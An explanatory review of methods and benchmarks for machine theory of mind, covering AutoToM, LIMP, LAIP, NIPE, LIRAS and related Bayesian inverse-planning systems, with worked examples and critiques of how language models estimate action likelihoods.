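Answering a question about a belief is easier than noticing during a task that a belief matters. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of agents, usually two or three, in a simulated home and gives them a job such as placing an object on a particular cabinet. A language model controls the agents. Each agent can enter only certain rooms, has some private information and can send only a few messages. The team succeeds if everything ends up in the right state. Afterwards, the agents answer questions about what their partners know.

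On the harder of two sets of tasks, the seven models tested answered 45.0% of these questions correctly on average but completed only about 5% of the tasks. No model completed any task in all three attempts. This is unsurprising, because a team with a 5% chance on each independent attempt would succeed on all three for about one task in 8,000.

Poor navigation probably doesn't explain the failures, because Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone had all the private information. They attributed 37 of the 40 failures they examined to problems with sharing or using knowledge. In one, the only agent that knew the right cabinet told its partners after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong one. In another, an agent repeatedly asked a partner to do something in a room the partner could not enter. An agent might well answer correctly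 if asked whether its partner knew about the cabinet, but agents get such questions only after the task ends.

Part of the gap between how well models answer questions about beliefs and how well they complete tasks comes from how the tasks were generated, so it would be too strong to conclude that models can report beliefs but not act on them. Juneja and colleagues generated new tasks partly from examples that GPT-5.4 and two other models had failed to complete, and used more of these examples for the harder set. This favours tasks that agents fail, whether or not they can answer the questions.

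On the standard set, Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of the tasks and answered 27.5% of the questions correctly. Gemini Flash scored 42.5% on the tasks and 27.5% on the questions, and GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both. An agent can evidently put a bowl in the right place without being able to say what its partner knows about it. The percentages are consistent with only 40 tasks per set, run three times each, so small differences between models mean little.

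### Finding the step that failed

When a model gives a wrong answer, researchers can locate the error by testing each step separately, giving the model the correct results of the earlier steps. Suppose Emily puts a cupcake in the fridge and goes into the hall. Her flatmate Tom moves the cupcake to the microwave. Emily sees this in a mirror, but Tom doesn't realise she is watching. Emily then comes back for the cupcake.

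| What the model receives | Question | Right answer | Error if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story | Who saw the cupcake being moved, and does Tom know that Emily saw? | Both saw it; Tom doesn't know that Emily did | Perception |
| The story and who saw what | Where does Emily think the cupcake is? | The microwave | Update |
| All that and each person's own belief about the cupcake | Where does Tom think Emily thinks it is? | The fridge | Nesting |
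| All that and what Tom thinks Emily believes | Which door would Tom be surprised to see Emily open first? | The microwave | Application |

1. Ask each question in a new conversation, so that an earlier mistake can't influence the next answer. The first wrong answer shows which step to suspect.
2. Add the correct result of that step to the original prompt and ask the original question again. If the model now answers correctly, that step was probably the cause. If it doesn't, there is another error further along.
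3. Repeat the test without the mirror. Emily's belief is then false, and the right answer to the second question changes to the fridge. A model that always reports the real location would pass that question in the first version and fail it in this one.
4. Change the wording and run each version several times, since a single wrong answer may be a random slip.

If the model answers all four questions correctly but still gets the original one wrong, it can do each step but doesn't combine them without help. A sensible remedy, similar to the reminder in SimpleToM, is to have it write down its answer to each question before the next one. When the original question is about Emily's goal, the question in the last row should instead be how likely her action would be under each candidate goal. A model that assigns a high probability to her shutting the door on the thing she wants has made an application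 error, even if it has correctly tracked what she knows.

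## When the hypotheses and the agent model are not given in advance

In BIP-ALM, the question supplies two hypotheses, only one person's actions need explaining, and the designers decided beforehand to model that person as having only a goal and a list of possible locations for an object. An observer in a real home rarely has any of this. If Emily opens the fridge while her flatmate Tom is looking for the cupcake, she may want it herself, be helping him, or be about to hide it, and the observer has to come up with these hypotheses.

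Later methods relax these restrictions one or two at a time.

### Two people in one scene

MuMA-ToM, Shi and colleagues' benchmark of two-person scenes, has 900 questions about 225 interactions in a simulated home. The questions are of three types:

- Belief: John asks Mary where the beer is. She says it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. If Mary was trying to hinder him, where is she least likely to have thought the beer was? (On the coffee table.)
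- Social goal: Jessica sends Kevin to a cabinet for a magazine, and there is none. If she knew what was in the cabinet, was she helping, hindering or indifferent? (Hindering.)
- Belief about a goal: David puts a book on a desk, and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. What did she think he wanted? (The book on the coffee table, if she was helping.)

The "if" clauses are there because one remark can't settle several unknowns at once. Here are some invented probabilities that Mary says "on the coffee table":

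| | She thinks the beer is on the coffee table | She thinks it is in the fridge |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to help | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| She wants to hinder | 0.05 | 0.40 |

If the four combinations have equal priors, the observer should assign a probability of 66% to "helpful and right" and 29% to "hindering and mistaken". If the question presupposes that she is hindering, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the fridge.

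In the question about Sarah, each option pairs a belief about David's goal with a social goal, and both wrong options contradict themselves. In one, Sarah thought the book was already where David wanted it and moved it to help him. A model could reject that option without weighing probabilities.

Shi and colleagues' method, LIMP, uses GPT-4o to write one hypothesis for each answer option, covering the person's beliefs about the home, their social goal and what they think the other person wants. For each hypothesis, LIMP then multiplies the probabilities of everything the person did and said, each conditioned on the hypothesis, the initial state and all that both people had done and said up to then. Everything is in plain English, so the language model needs no fine-tuning on special notation. LIMP keeps the whole history in the prompt instead of keeping a separate record of beliefs, so the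 prompt grows as the event goes on and the language model has to infer what each person knows.

LIMP scored 76.6%. People scored 93.5%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the general models tested, scored 56.4%. BIP-ALM scored 33.9%, which is unsurprising because it has no variable for what one person thinks another wants, and its LLaMA 2 was trained only on examples of people searching alone. LIMP did much better on beliefs (93.4%) than on social goals (67.7%) or beliefs about goals (68.7%).

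Most of the improvement came from inverse planning. Without it, LIMP scored 55.3%, and GPT-4o scored 53.2% even with a correct list of the actions. Shi and colleagues suggest that a language model can more easily write a lie for a character who wants to mislead someone than recognise that a character is lying. If so, it makes sense to have the model reason forwards from each hypothesis and to use Bayes' rule to work back from the actions to the hypotheses.

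### Having the language model propose the explanations

LIMP still gets its hypotheses from the answer options. In LAIP, the method Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) present in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, the language model writes the hypotheses itself. It then reasons about what the person would do under each one and states a probability for each possible action. A program scales those probabilities to add up to 1 and computes the posterior.

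Their first test resembles the food truck experiment. Someone walks between rooms looking for lunch, and only certain rooms give a view of whether a restaurant is open. The person goes towards the Japanese restaurant, turns back when it comes into view, and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, this suggests that the person likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. If it is open, the same path suggests no strong preference.

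GPT-4o had written 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes, so a uniform prior gives each one 5%. These are the average probabilities that each method gave to "Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican" when the Japanese restaurant was closed:

| Method, all with GPT-4o | Probability |
|---|---|
| LAIP | 48.4% |
| Step-by-step prompt | 11.9% |
| ReAct, which alternates reasoning and acting | 3.7% |
| Plain prompt | 1.2% |
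| Reflexion, which adds rounds of self-criticism | 0.3% |

The last three values are below the prior, so with these methods the walk counted as evidence against the best explanation. ReAct and Reflexion raised the probability that the person liked Chinese food, which is what the person ended up eating. When the Japanese restaurant was open, LAIP gave the same hypothesis only 0.3%.

A second experiment used ten different paths and seven language models. With GPT-4o, LAIP's posteriors correlated at 0.94 with those of an exact Bayesian calculation. Gelpí and colleagues also had the language models compute the posterior from the table of likelihoods. This made no real difference for GPT-4o, but several smaller models did much worse. A few lines of code can compute the posterior exactly, so there is little reason to leave this step to a language model.

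On MMToM-QA's goal questions, LAIP with GPT-4 scored 67.5%, ahead of the 61.7% scored by fine-tuned BIP-ALM with GPT-J using only the text. LAIP's biggest gain over GPT-4 alone was on questions like the one about Mary and the chips, where GPT-4 had almost always failed and LAIP scored 80.4%. But on goal questions where the agent has a false belief, LAIP scored only 46.6%, compared with 68.0% for BIP-ALM.

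Generated hypotheses can also overlap. If five of the 20 say in different words that someone likes Japanese food, a uniform prior gives that idea a 25% probability before the person has moved. Merging near-duplicates or setting the priors by hand would prevent this. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped explanations, and Bayes' rule can't correct for this if every explanation on the list is a stereotype.

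### Using a small tuned model to correct a large one

The planner that Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues developed keeps BIP-ALM's given hypotheses and its single agent. It removes a different restriction, the need to fine-tune whichever model supplies the likelihoods. It uses three models: a large untuned one, a small untuned one, and a tuned copy of the small one. The corrected probability of an action is

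P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_small, tuned(action) / P_small, untuned(action)

The ratio shows how far the training moved the small model, and the formula applies the same shift to the large one. Suppose Mary has opened the cabinet with the chips in it and can either close it or take them. These numbers are invented:

| Probability that she closes it | Large | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Large, corrected |
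|---|---|---|---|---|
| If she wants the chips | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| If she wants a condiment bottle | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

In the first row, closing gets 0.70 × 0.10/0.80, or about 0.09, and taking the chips gets 0.30 × 0.90/0.20, or 1.35. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.06 for closing. The large model alone gave a likelihood ratio of 1, which favours neither hypothesis, and the correction changes it to about 15 in favour of the condiment bottle.

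With video and text, Llama 3.1 405B scored 69.4% on MMToM-QA by itself and 81.3% with an 8-billion-parameter model correcting it. The best version of BIP-ALM scored 76.7%. On questions like Mary's, the correction raised Llama's score from 21% to about 76%. Adding the small model's scores to the large one's gave only 74.7% overall, so dividing by the untuned model matters.

The tuned 8B model scored 75.7% on its own, so the tuning accounts for more of the final result than the size of the large model does. Replacing a corrected 70B model with the 405B one added only 2 points. Llama 3.3, a newer 70B model, reached 82.0% with the correction and 80.2% when Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned it directly. Someone who can fine-tune the model they want to use would probably lose little by fine-tuning it directly.

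The correction also worked on questions set in unfamiliar places, such as outer space and a medieval castle, where the 405B version scored between 79.7% and 80.5%. This shows that the method doesn't depend on apartment vocabulary, but it is not a severe test, because people search the castle the same way the simulator's people search a kitchen.

### How AutoToM builds a model of the agent

AutoToM, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, goes furthest in removing what BIP-ALM takes as given. It chooses which mental variables to include, how much of the past to consider, and which values each variable might have. GPT-4o does the language work in most of their experiments, and ordinary code combines the probabilities. For each question, AutoToM does the following:

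1. Extract what is observable. The language model lists the states, actions and remarks in the story and puts them in order.
2. Propose a minimal model. It picks only the variables that the question seems to need from a short menu: state, observation, belief, action and goal. It starts with the last time step alone.
3. Sample hypotheses. For each hidden variable, it suggests a few possible values, such as "Emily believes the cupcake is in the fridge".
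4. Prune them. The program drops any value with a very low probability given what it depends on, such as Emily seeing the table when she is out in the hall.
5. Estimate the conditional probabilities. The language model judges each link, such as how likely an action is given a belief and a goal. The program multiplies these and adds up the results over every variable that the question isn't about.
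6. Score the model of the agent, and add variables or earlier time steps if that improves the score.

The score in step 6 is called the utility:

U = −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables), where H = −Σ p ln p

H is the entropy of the posterior over the answers. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and ln 2 (about 0.693) when two answers have half each. Adding a variable is worthwhile only if it lowers the entropy by more than 0.02.

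This example returns to Emily and uses invented probabilities. The wine glass is on the table in front of her, the cupcake is in the microwave, and she opens the fridge. We want to infer whether she wants the cupcake or the glass.

In the minimal model, her goal is the only hidden variable, and she knows where everything is. Opening the fridge then makes no sense for either goal, so the language model gives it a probability of 0.05 in both cases. The posterior is 50/50, and the utility is −0.693 − 0.02 = −0.713.

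Next, AutoToM tries adding her belief. She hasn't seen the cupcake, so she might think it is in the fridge or in the microwave, with probability 0.5 each. If she wants it, she opens the fridge with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, which averages to 0.425. If she wants the glass, the probability stays at 0.05 because she can see it. The posterior probability that she wants the cupcake is 0.425/0.475, or about 0.89. The entropy falls to 0.336, and the utility rises to −0.376.

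Adding a separate variable for what she observed would subtract another 0.02 from the utility. If the posterior stayed at 0.89, the utility would fall to −0.396, so AutoToM would leave the variable out.

If the utility is still below −0.693 when adding another variable no longer raises it, AutoToM goes back one time step and repeats the process. In one MMToM-QA question, Mark takes 23 actions and is about to open a microwave at the end. The last action alone gives a posterior probability of 0.998 that he thinks the salmon he wants is inside, so AutoToM does not use the other 22.

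AutoToM searches only 30 possible configurations at each time step, all built from the same few variables, so it could represent Emily being bored or having forgotten what she came for only if it could describe that as a goal or a belief. For nested beliefs, it samples one state that the first person might believe is real, assumes that person does believe it, and repeats this for the next person. This keeps the calculation small but discards the first person's uncertainty.

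The paper's pseudocode also differs slightly from its text. In the text, AutoToM accepts the minimal model immediately if its utility is above the threshold, whereas in the pseudocode it always tries adding variables first. Anyone rebuilding the method has to pick one, and the choice affects the amount of computation and some of the answers.

### Confidence is not accuracy

The utility rises whenever the posterior becomes more concentrated, whether or not the answer is right. This is a sensible guide when the estimated probabilities are accurate, because informative evidence lowers entropy on average and an answer with 95% probability is right more often than one with 60%. But if the estimates are wrong, the search may stop at an incorrect answer that has been assigned a high probability.

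In an example from Zhang, Jin and colleagues, a chef named Kofi puts peanut butter in a groundnut soup. An apprentice replaces it with tomato paste, and Kofi carries on cooking. AutoToM inferred that Kofi had seen the tomato paste, which isn't stated in the story, and recorded his goal without noting that he wanted peanut butter in the soup. It concluded that he believed the soup contained tomato paste. It reached the right answer only after a person pointed out both errors.

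The utility also doesn't measure how well the model explains what the person did. Suppose Emily opened the fridge because she wanted milk, but the options are still the cupcake and the wine glass. If the action has probability 0.02 under the cupcake and 0.0002 under the wine glass, the posterior is 99% for the cupcake and the utility is excellent, although neither option explains the action well. Bayesian model comparison normally scores a model by the probability it gives to the observed data, which here is about 0.01, so a model that gave the action probability 0.3 would score higher. Printing this probability next to the posterior is easy and would expose many missing hypotheses. It also helps to include a hypothesis for behaviour that the others don't cover, like "the agent chooses at random", which was on Gelpí and colleagues' list.

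Choosing whichever addition raises the utility most creates another bias. If the likelihoods are noisy, this rule favours additions whose errors push the posterior furthest from 50/50, so the final probabilities will tend to be too extreme.

The stopping threshold is lenient as well. With two answers and three hidden variables, AutoToM stops looking at earlier steps once the leading answer reaches a probability of about 67%. Even with perfect calibration, an answer accepted at that point would be wrong about a third of the time. This is acceptable in a multiple-choice test, where every question must be answered, but a robot that will act on the inference should use a stricter threshold.

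### Five benchmarks

These figures are the percentages of correct answers in the paper's June 2025 revision, which has the same title as the NeurIPS 2025 version. In an earlier version, AutoToM's average was 80.9%.

| Method | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.0 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| SimToM | 79.9 | 77.5 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
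| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 49.7 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 69.1 |
| o3-mini-high | 73.1 | 86.9 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 78.0 | 82.8 | 54.0 | 82.6 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| BIP-ALM | 55.6 | 50.3 | 56.2 | 33.9 | 14.5 | 42.1 |
| LIMP | 44.6 | 61.7 | 55.3 | 76.6 | 6.5 | 48.9 |
| AutoToM | 88.3 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 82.4 |

AutoToM and SimToM both used GPT-4o here, so AutoToM's 19-point lead over plain GPT-4o comes from the method. Its lead over the reasoning models is less consistent across benchmarks. Its 8-point lead over Gemini would fall to 3 points without MMToM-QA. On Hi-ToM, AutoToM scored slightly below both Gemini and o3-mini-high. It scored 55.0% on the fourth-order questions, compared with 77.5% for o3-mini-high, although each order had only 40 questions.

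These reasoning models date from early 2025, and GPT-5.4 has since done better on Hi-ToM. But on MMToM-QA's goal questions, even GPT-5.4 by itself scored lower than AutoToM did with the much older GPT-4o.

AutoToM scored 96.7% on MMToM-QA's belief questions and 69.3% on its goal questions. The fine-tuned BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2, using video and text, had scored 80.3% and 73.3%. AutoToM's advantage is therefore entirely on the belief questions, which a program could answer perfectly by checking only whether the person is about to open the named container. On the goal questions, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues' corrected 405B model did better than both, scoring about 77%.

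The low scores for BIP-ALM also need careful interpretation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o rather than a model fine-tuned on household searches, which probably explains why it scored 20 points lower on MMToM-QA than in the original paper. They say all the model-based methods used GPT-4o, but the 33.9% on MuMA-ToM seems to be Shi and colleagues' earlier result for the fine-tuned LLaMA 2, which it matches on every question type. Scores for the reasoning models also vary between papers. DeepSeek-R1 got 49.7% on MMToM-QA in Zhang, Jin and colleagues' test and 61.5% in Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues' text-only test.

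BigToM's backward questions show how searching over variables can improve an inference. In one story, Kavya, a florist, sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them, and she then starts making a bouquet with them. The minimal model contains only her observation and belief, and the story doesn't say whether she saw the damage, so the posterior is 50/50 on whether she thinks the roses are fresh. When AutoToM adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, the probability that she thinks they are fresh rises to 97%.

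SimToM scored 25% on the backward questions with true beliefs and 75% on those with false beliefs. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if filtering had removed the character's action and GPT-4o had given the same answer to both versions of each story. AutoToM scored 73.0% and 78.5% on the same two sets.

### Ablations and cost

Zhang, Jin and colleagues also removed parts of AutoToM one at a time. The table shows averages over the five benchmarks:

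| Version | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoToM | 82.4 | 10,000 | 27 |
| No pruning of hypotheses | 81.2 | 15,300 | 44 |
| Same POMDP model for every question | 72.6 | 13,100 | 30 |
| No added variables | 77.5 | 9,300 | 24 |
| Last time step only | 69.1 | 6,700 | 16 |
| All time steps | 77.9 | 19,000 | 47 |

Pruning mainly reduces computation. Using the same single-agent POMDP on every benchmark lowers accuracy most on MuMA-ToM, from 81.4% to 50.8%, and hardly at all on MMToM-QA, where that model is the right one. So when an observer knows what kind of situation to expect, choosing the model by hand may work as well as choosing it automatically. The released code allows this, and comparing the automatic choice with a hand-written model is a good check.

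AutoToM was less accurate when it used all the time steps, probably because small errors in its likelihood estimates accumulate. A longer record should help if the estimates are accurate. Choosing how far back to look may help partly by limiting how many bad estimates are multiplied together. On MMToM-QA, it also reduces the tokens per question from 44,500 to 8,000.

In all five benchmarks, the possible answers come with the question, and AutoToM generates values only for the other variables. In a separate test, it knows the four kinds of task in advance but not the particular goal. A helper in a simulated home watches someone set a table or put away groceries, and has to guess the goal and assist. AutoToM keeps up to 20 candidate goals, updates their probabilities after each action, drops any below 10% and samples replacements. With its help, tasks went 27.7% faster, compared with 6.8% when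 GPT-4o proposed the goals and 6.3% when the helper picked a goal at random.

GPT-4o proposed a new set of goals at each step from the current state and action, without carrying any probabilities forward, so much of AutoToM's advantage may come from using earlier evidence rather than from its choice of model. The 10% rule is odd if taken literally, because 20 equally likely goals have 5% each, and after one uninformative action they would all fall below the threshold and be dropped.

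### Three ways to get a likelihood

Every method here needs action likelihoods. BIP-ALM and the planner that corrects a large model compute them from the probabilities of the action's tokens. This gives a fine-grained score in a single pass, but the score is sensitive to how the action is worded and how the probabilities are normalised. Access can also be an obstacle, because commercial chat models that return log-probabilities usually do so only for text they have generated, not for an action that the observer supplies.

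The second way is to ask the model for a judgement. AutoToM describes a goal, a belief and an action to GPT-4o and has it answer A for "likely" or B for "unlikely". One can use the probability of A as the score, which requires generating only one token. LAIP has the model reason first and then state a probability for each action.

LAIP answered 80.4% of the questions like Mary's correctly, against 21% for the untuned Llama 3.1 405B. This suggests that judgements can capture information that token probabilities miss, though the comparison is imperfect because the models and inputs differed. Still, a model that reasons about someone closing the door on the chips she wants has a good chance of identifying this as strange.

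Asking a model whether an action is likely doesn't measure how probable that action is compared with everything else the agent could do. Suppose Emily wants the cupcake and there are four closed places to look. If she has no idea where it is, she opens the microwave first with probability 0.25. If she is sure it is in the microwave, the probability is perhaps 0.95, so the true likelihood ratio is 3.8. One of AutoToM's prompts tells the model to count anything possible but uncertain as likely, so the two scores might instead be 0.95 and 0.99, a ratio of only 1.04. Such judgements are useful for ruling out hypotheses but rank the remaining ones poorly. LAIP avoids this problem by dividing 100% among a list of actions, as long as the list is complete.

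AutoToM's prompts also contain rules about behaviour, for example that someone who wants to hinder others will probably say something different from what they believe. The rules are reasonable and fit MuMA-ToM closely, but they mean that a person has still written part of the agent model by hand.

The third way is to have the language model generate likely actions under each hypothesis and then compare them with what happened. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a building game. A person and a robot place nine coloured pieces on a small grid, and each can see only their own flat picture of how one side of the finished structure should look. For each picture the person might have, one prompt generates moves the person would plausibly make. Another prompt rates how well these fit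 the person's actual moves, and the rating serves as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

In a pilot with five graduate students, pairs finished in fewer steps and people trusted the robot more than with the same system without goal inference or with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The sample is too small to establish much, and the study did not compare this way of getting a likelihood with the other two. The published equations may also count evidence repeatedly, because each rating covers the person's whole history of moves and the update multiplies it by a belief that already reflects the earlier moves. Rating only the latest move, or starting again from the prior each time, would avoid this.

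Generating actions works with any chat model and doesn't require a list of possible actions in advance, but it estimates the likelihood of rare actions poorly. If an action has probability 0.05 under a hypothesis, 20 independent samples will miss it 36% of the time, and the resulting likelihood of zero would permanently eliminate that hypothesis. Adding a small constant to every count prevents this, but the estimates remain rough for rare actions, which are the most informative evidence.

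The comparison step can also weaken the evidence. In an open-ended test by Gelpí and colleagues, LAIP inferred what a coworker called Alice likes to eat from four meals, most of which she had chosen for reasons such as illness or a lack of options. For each scene, LAIP generated six possible actions and weighted them by how similar their wording was to what Alice did, using a softmax over cosine similarities. LAIP gave 37% to her real tastes, Thai and Indian food, while a simple prompt gave them 5% and mostly concluded that she liked plain food.

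Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so this softmax is nearly flat. Suppose one generated action has a similarity of 0.9 to the observed one and the other five have 0.3. The matching action gets only 27% of the weight. If its probability is 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under another, the likelihood ratio should be 8, but the weighted average gives about 1.5. Multiplying the similarities by 10 before the softmax would raise the ratio to about 7.8. If the observed action is one of a few known commands, exact matching avoids the problem.

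## Checking whether the action probabilities can be trusted

The accuracy of a posterior depends on the likelihoods used to compute it. When Emily opens the microwave, the likelihood under the cupcake hypothesis should be the fraction of people who would open it at that point if they wanted a cupcake and thought there might be one inside. A language model's estimate can be far from this fraction and still favour the right goal, so accuracy on two-option questions is a weak test of the estimate.

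A more direct check is to compare the model's predictions with what people actually did. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) did this for 9,831 gambling problems, such as whether to take $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When the prompt asked what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o's answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

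Step-by-step reasoning also removed the uncertainty from the predictions. In a sample of 1,000 problems, repeated runs always gave the same answer, so the predicted probabilities were effectively 0 or 1. For GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64 but increased the mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. For an observer inferring goals and beliefs, the added error outweighs the better correlation. If 30% of people take the worse gamble and the model gives that choice a probability of zero, seeing it once will rule out the true hypothesis.

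GPT-4o did very well in the other direction, inferring what a chooser preferred from 47 observed choices. Its inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. Liu and colleagues explain that people also expect others to be more rational than people really are. So a system can agree almost perfectly with human observers even when it assigns the wrong probabilities to human actions. People probably search kitchens more sensibly than they gamble, so these errors may be smaller in kitchen tasks. But the difference between matching observers and predicting actions still matters for the systems below, because their evaluations mostly measure agreement with observers.

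### How the likelihoods go wrong

A model may plan badly. Suppose the cupcake is on a high shelf and Emily walks away from it to fetch a stool. Anyone who works out her plan will take this as evidence that she wants the cupcake, but a model that only checks whether she is getting closer will take it as evidence that she doesn't. Longer plans are harder for newer models too. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested models on tasks that required them to act so that others would form particular beliefs. In the false-belief tasks, each additional goal multiplied Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success by about 0.41. At that rate, a model that succeeds 70% of the time with one goal would succeed 49% of the time with two and 28% with three.

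Sometimes the model makes an error only because it lacks a fact about the physical world. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many errors on altered theory-of-mind tests disappear when the prompt spells out what the scene implies. For example, if the microwave has a glass door, it helps to add to the prompt that Emily can see what is inside.

A model may also predict what usually comes next in text instead of what this agent would do. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2023) described an obstacle course where a key opens only doors of a *different* colour. GPT-3.5's judgements about the player's goal correlated negatively with people's, apparently because it kept matching red keys to red doors. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls a theory of mind "associative" if it maps cues to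 behaviour in this way, without treating mental states as causes.

Hypotheses that mean nearly the same thing can get different scores. "Emily wants a glass" and "Emily wants a wine glass" should make almost the same predictions in a kitchen with only wine glasses. Suppose that rewording a prompt shifts the log-probability of an action by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between the log-probabilities under two hypotheses then has a standard deviation of about 0.42, so wording alone would often produce a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of either hypothesis.

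Over a long sequence, independent random errors partly cancel, but a constant lean towards one goal adds up. If the log ratio at each step has an independent random error of 0.3, the total error after 36 steps is about 1.8, which changes the ratio by a factor of about 6. The constant 10% lean in the earlier example is smaller at each step but distorts the final ratio about five times as much. One remedy is to score only the points where the person had a real choice, and to fix the rule for selecting those points before anyone sees the result.

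Finally, the agent may not be rational in the way the model assumes. Emily looks in the fridge, finds no cupcake, and opens it again a minute later. A strict policy might give the second look a probability of 0.01 if she wants the cupcake and 0.30 if she wants milk, which favours milk by 30 to 1. But people sometimes look twice, and if someone who wants the cupcake does so 5% of the time, the ratio is only 6 to 1.

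When a prompt ends with an empty action field, the model is in effect choosing for Emily, and models' own choices often differ from people's. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) found that all six models it tested, which are now old, differed significantly from people on 21 of 30 tasks. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also differed from people in how they picked goals to practise.

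### Letting a planner compute the likelihood

Another design uses the language model only to translate a description of the scene into a formal planning problem. An ordinary planner then computes the cost of each action for each goal. The Boltzmann rule converts those costs into action likelihoods, and a program applies Bayes' rule.

NIPE does this for the obstacle course, where a player called Alice is trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy. In one scenario, the gold trophy is 2 steps east of her, the silver is 3 steps south and the bronze is 5 steps south. She walks 4 steps south. People and NIPE favour the bronze because she has walked past the silver, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favour the silver.

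NIPE's prior is inversely proportional to the number of steps needed to reach each trophy, which gives the silver 1/3 and the bronze 1/5 before rescaling. Alice's first three steps are equally likely for both and practically rule out the gold, so the silver leads with a probability of about 0.62 when she reaches it. If β = 1 and picking up a trophy counts as one step, she then walks on with probability 0.56 if she wants the bronze and 0.09 if she wants the silver. That step multiplies the odds of bronze over silver by about 6.4 and raises the bronze's probability to 0.79.

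Ying and colleagues had 46 people rate how likely each trophy was to be the agent's goal, across 18 scenarios. NIPE's posteriors correlated with the average ratings at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. NIPE used GPT-3.5 as its translator, so GPT-3.5 could write the problem down well enough even though it did very poorly at the inference. The team excluded six people who mostly disagreed with the majority, which probably raises the correlation for any method that tracks the consensus.

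LaBToM, the model mentioned earlier that stores a game player's belief as weighted possible states, extends the approach to language about beliefs. People watched a player search boxes for keys and rated sentences about what the player believed. LaBToM used a language model to translate each sentence into a formula, then checked the formula using probabilities from a planner-based model of the player. Its ratings tracked people's closely, and better than those of GPT-4o and Gemini. This included ratings of sentences with "might" or "must" and sentences about false beliefs.

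In both systems, people wrote much of the agent model. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, in which a language model writes this part too. Gemini 2.0 Flash uses the instructions given to human participants to write the rules of the world and list the agent's possible goals, beliefs and costs. It also reads object positions from the images.

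The tests included the food truck scenarios, an astronaut who crosses different terrains to collect packages, and mazes with keys, doors and gems. The table shows correlations with people's average judgements. In the "no planner" column, Gemini wrote the formal model and then answered the question itself, without a planner. The last column shows how well one half of the participants agreed with the other.

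| Judgement | LIRAS | o3 | GPT-4o | No planner | People, split in half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | −0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.19 | – |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | −0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.17 | −0.08 | – |
| Maze: a key opens one door of its colour | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
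| Maze: each door needs two keys | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Maze: keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Maze: a key opens a door of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.80 |
| Maze: two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

LIRAS is far more consistent than the others, although o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored slightly higher on three of the nine rows. On the food trucks, LIRAS did about as well on beliefs as the model that Baker and colleagues built by hand (0.78), but less well on desires (0.91).

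The mazes with reusable keys show what the planner contributes. In one maze, the agent heads for a blue key that is further away than others. If each key works only once, this suggests the agent wants gem B, since there are closer keys for the other gems. If keys are reusable, the blue key also opens the way to gem A, and both people and LIRAS rated the two gems about equally. The other models still favoured B.

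LIRAS's scores on the mazes could still improve, even though they are close to the agreement between halves of the participants. Averages over all 20 participants are more reliable than averages over the 10 in each half. If the split-half figures are uncorrected, a perfect model could score about 0.94 where the halves agree at 0.78.

With a planner, "close fridge" gets a low probability because leaving the apple behind makes no progress towards having it, however often "close" follows "open" in text. Once the goal is translated correctly, rewording it has no effect, and anyone can read the formal model to check its assumptions. But a person or a model must be able to write the domain down. LIRAS works on grids, which Gemini reads one cell at a time, and its instructions have to list the available actions and rules, even the rule that agents can't walk through buildings. LIRAS resamples the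 translation until the program runs, which catches syntax errors but not wrong rules that still run. It also still has difficulty with competition between agents.

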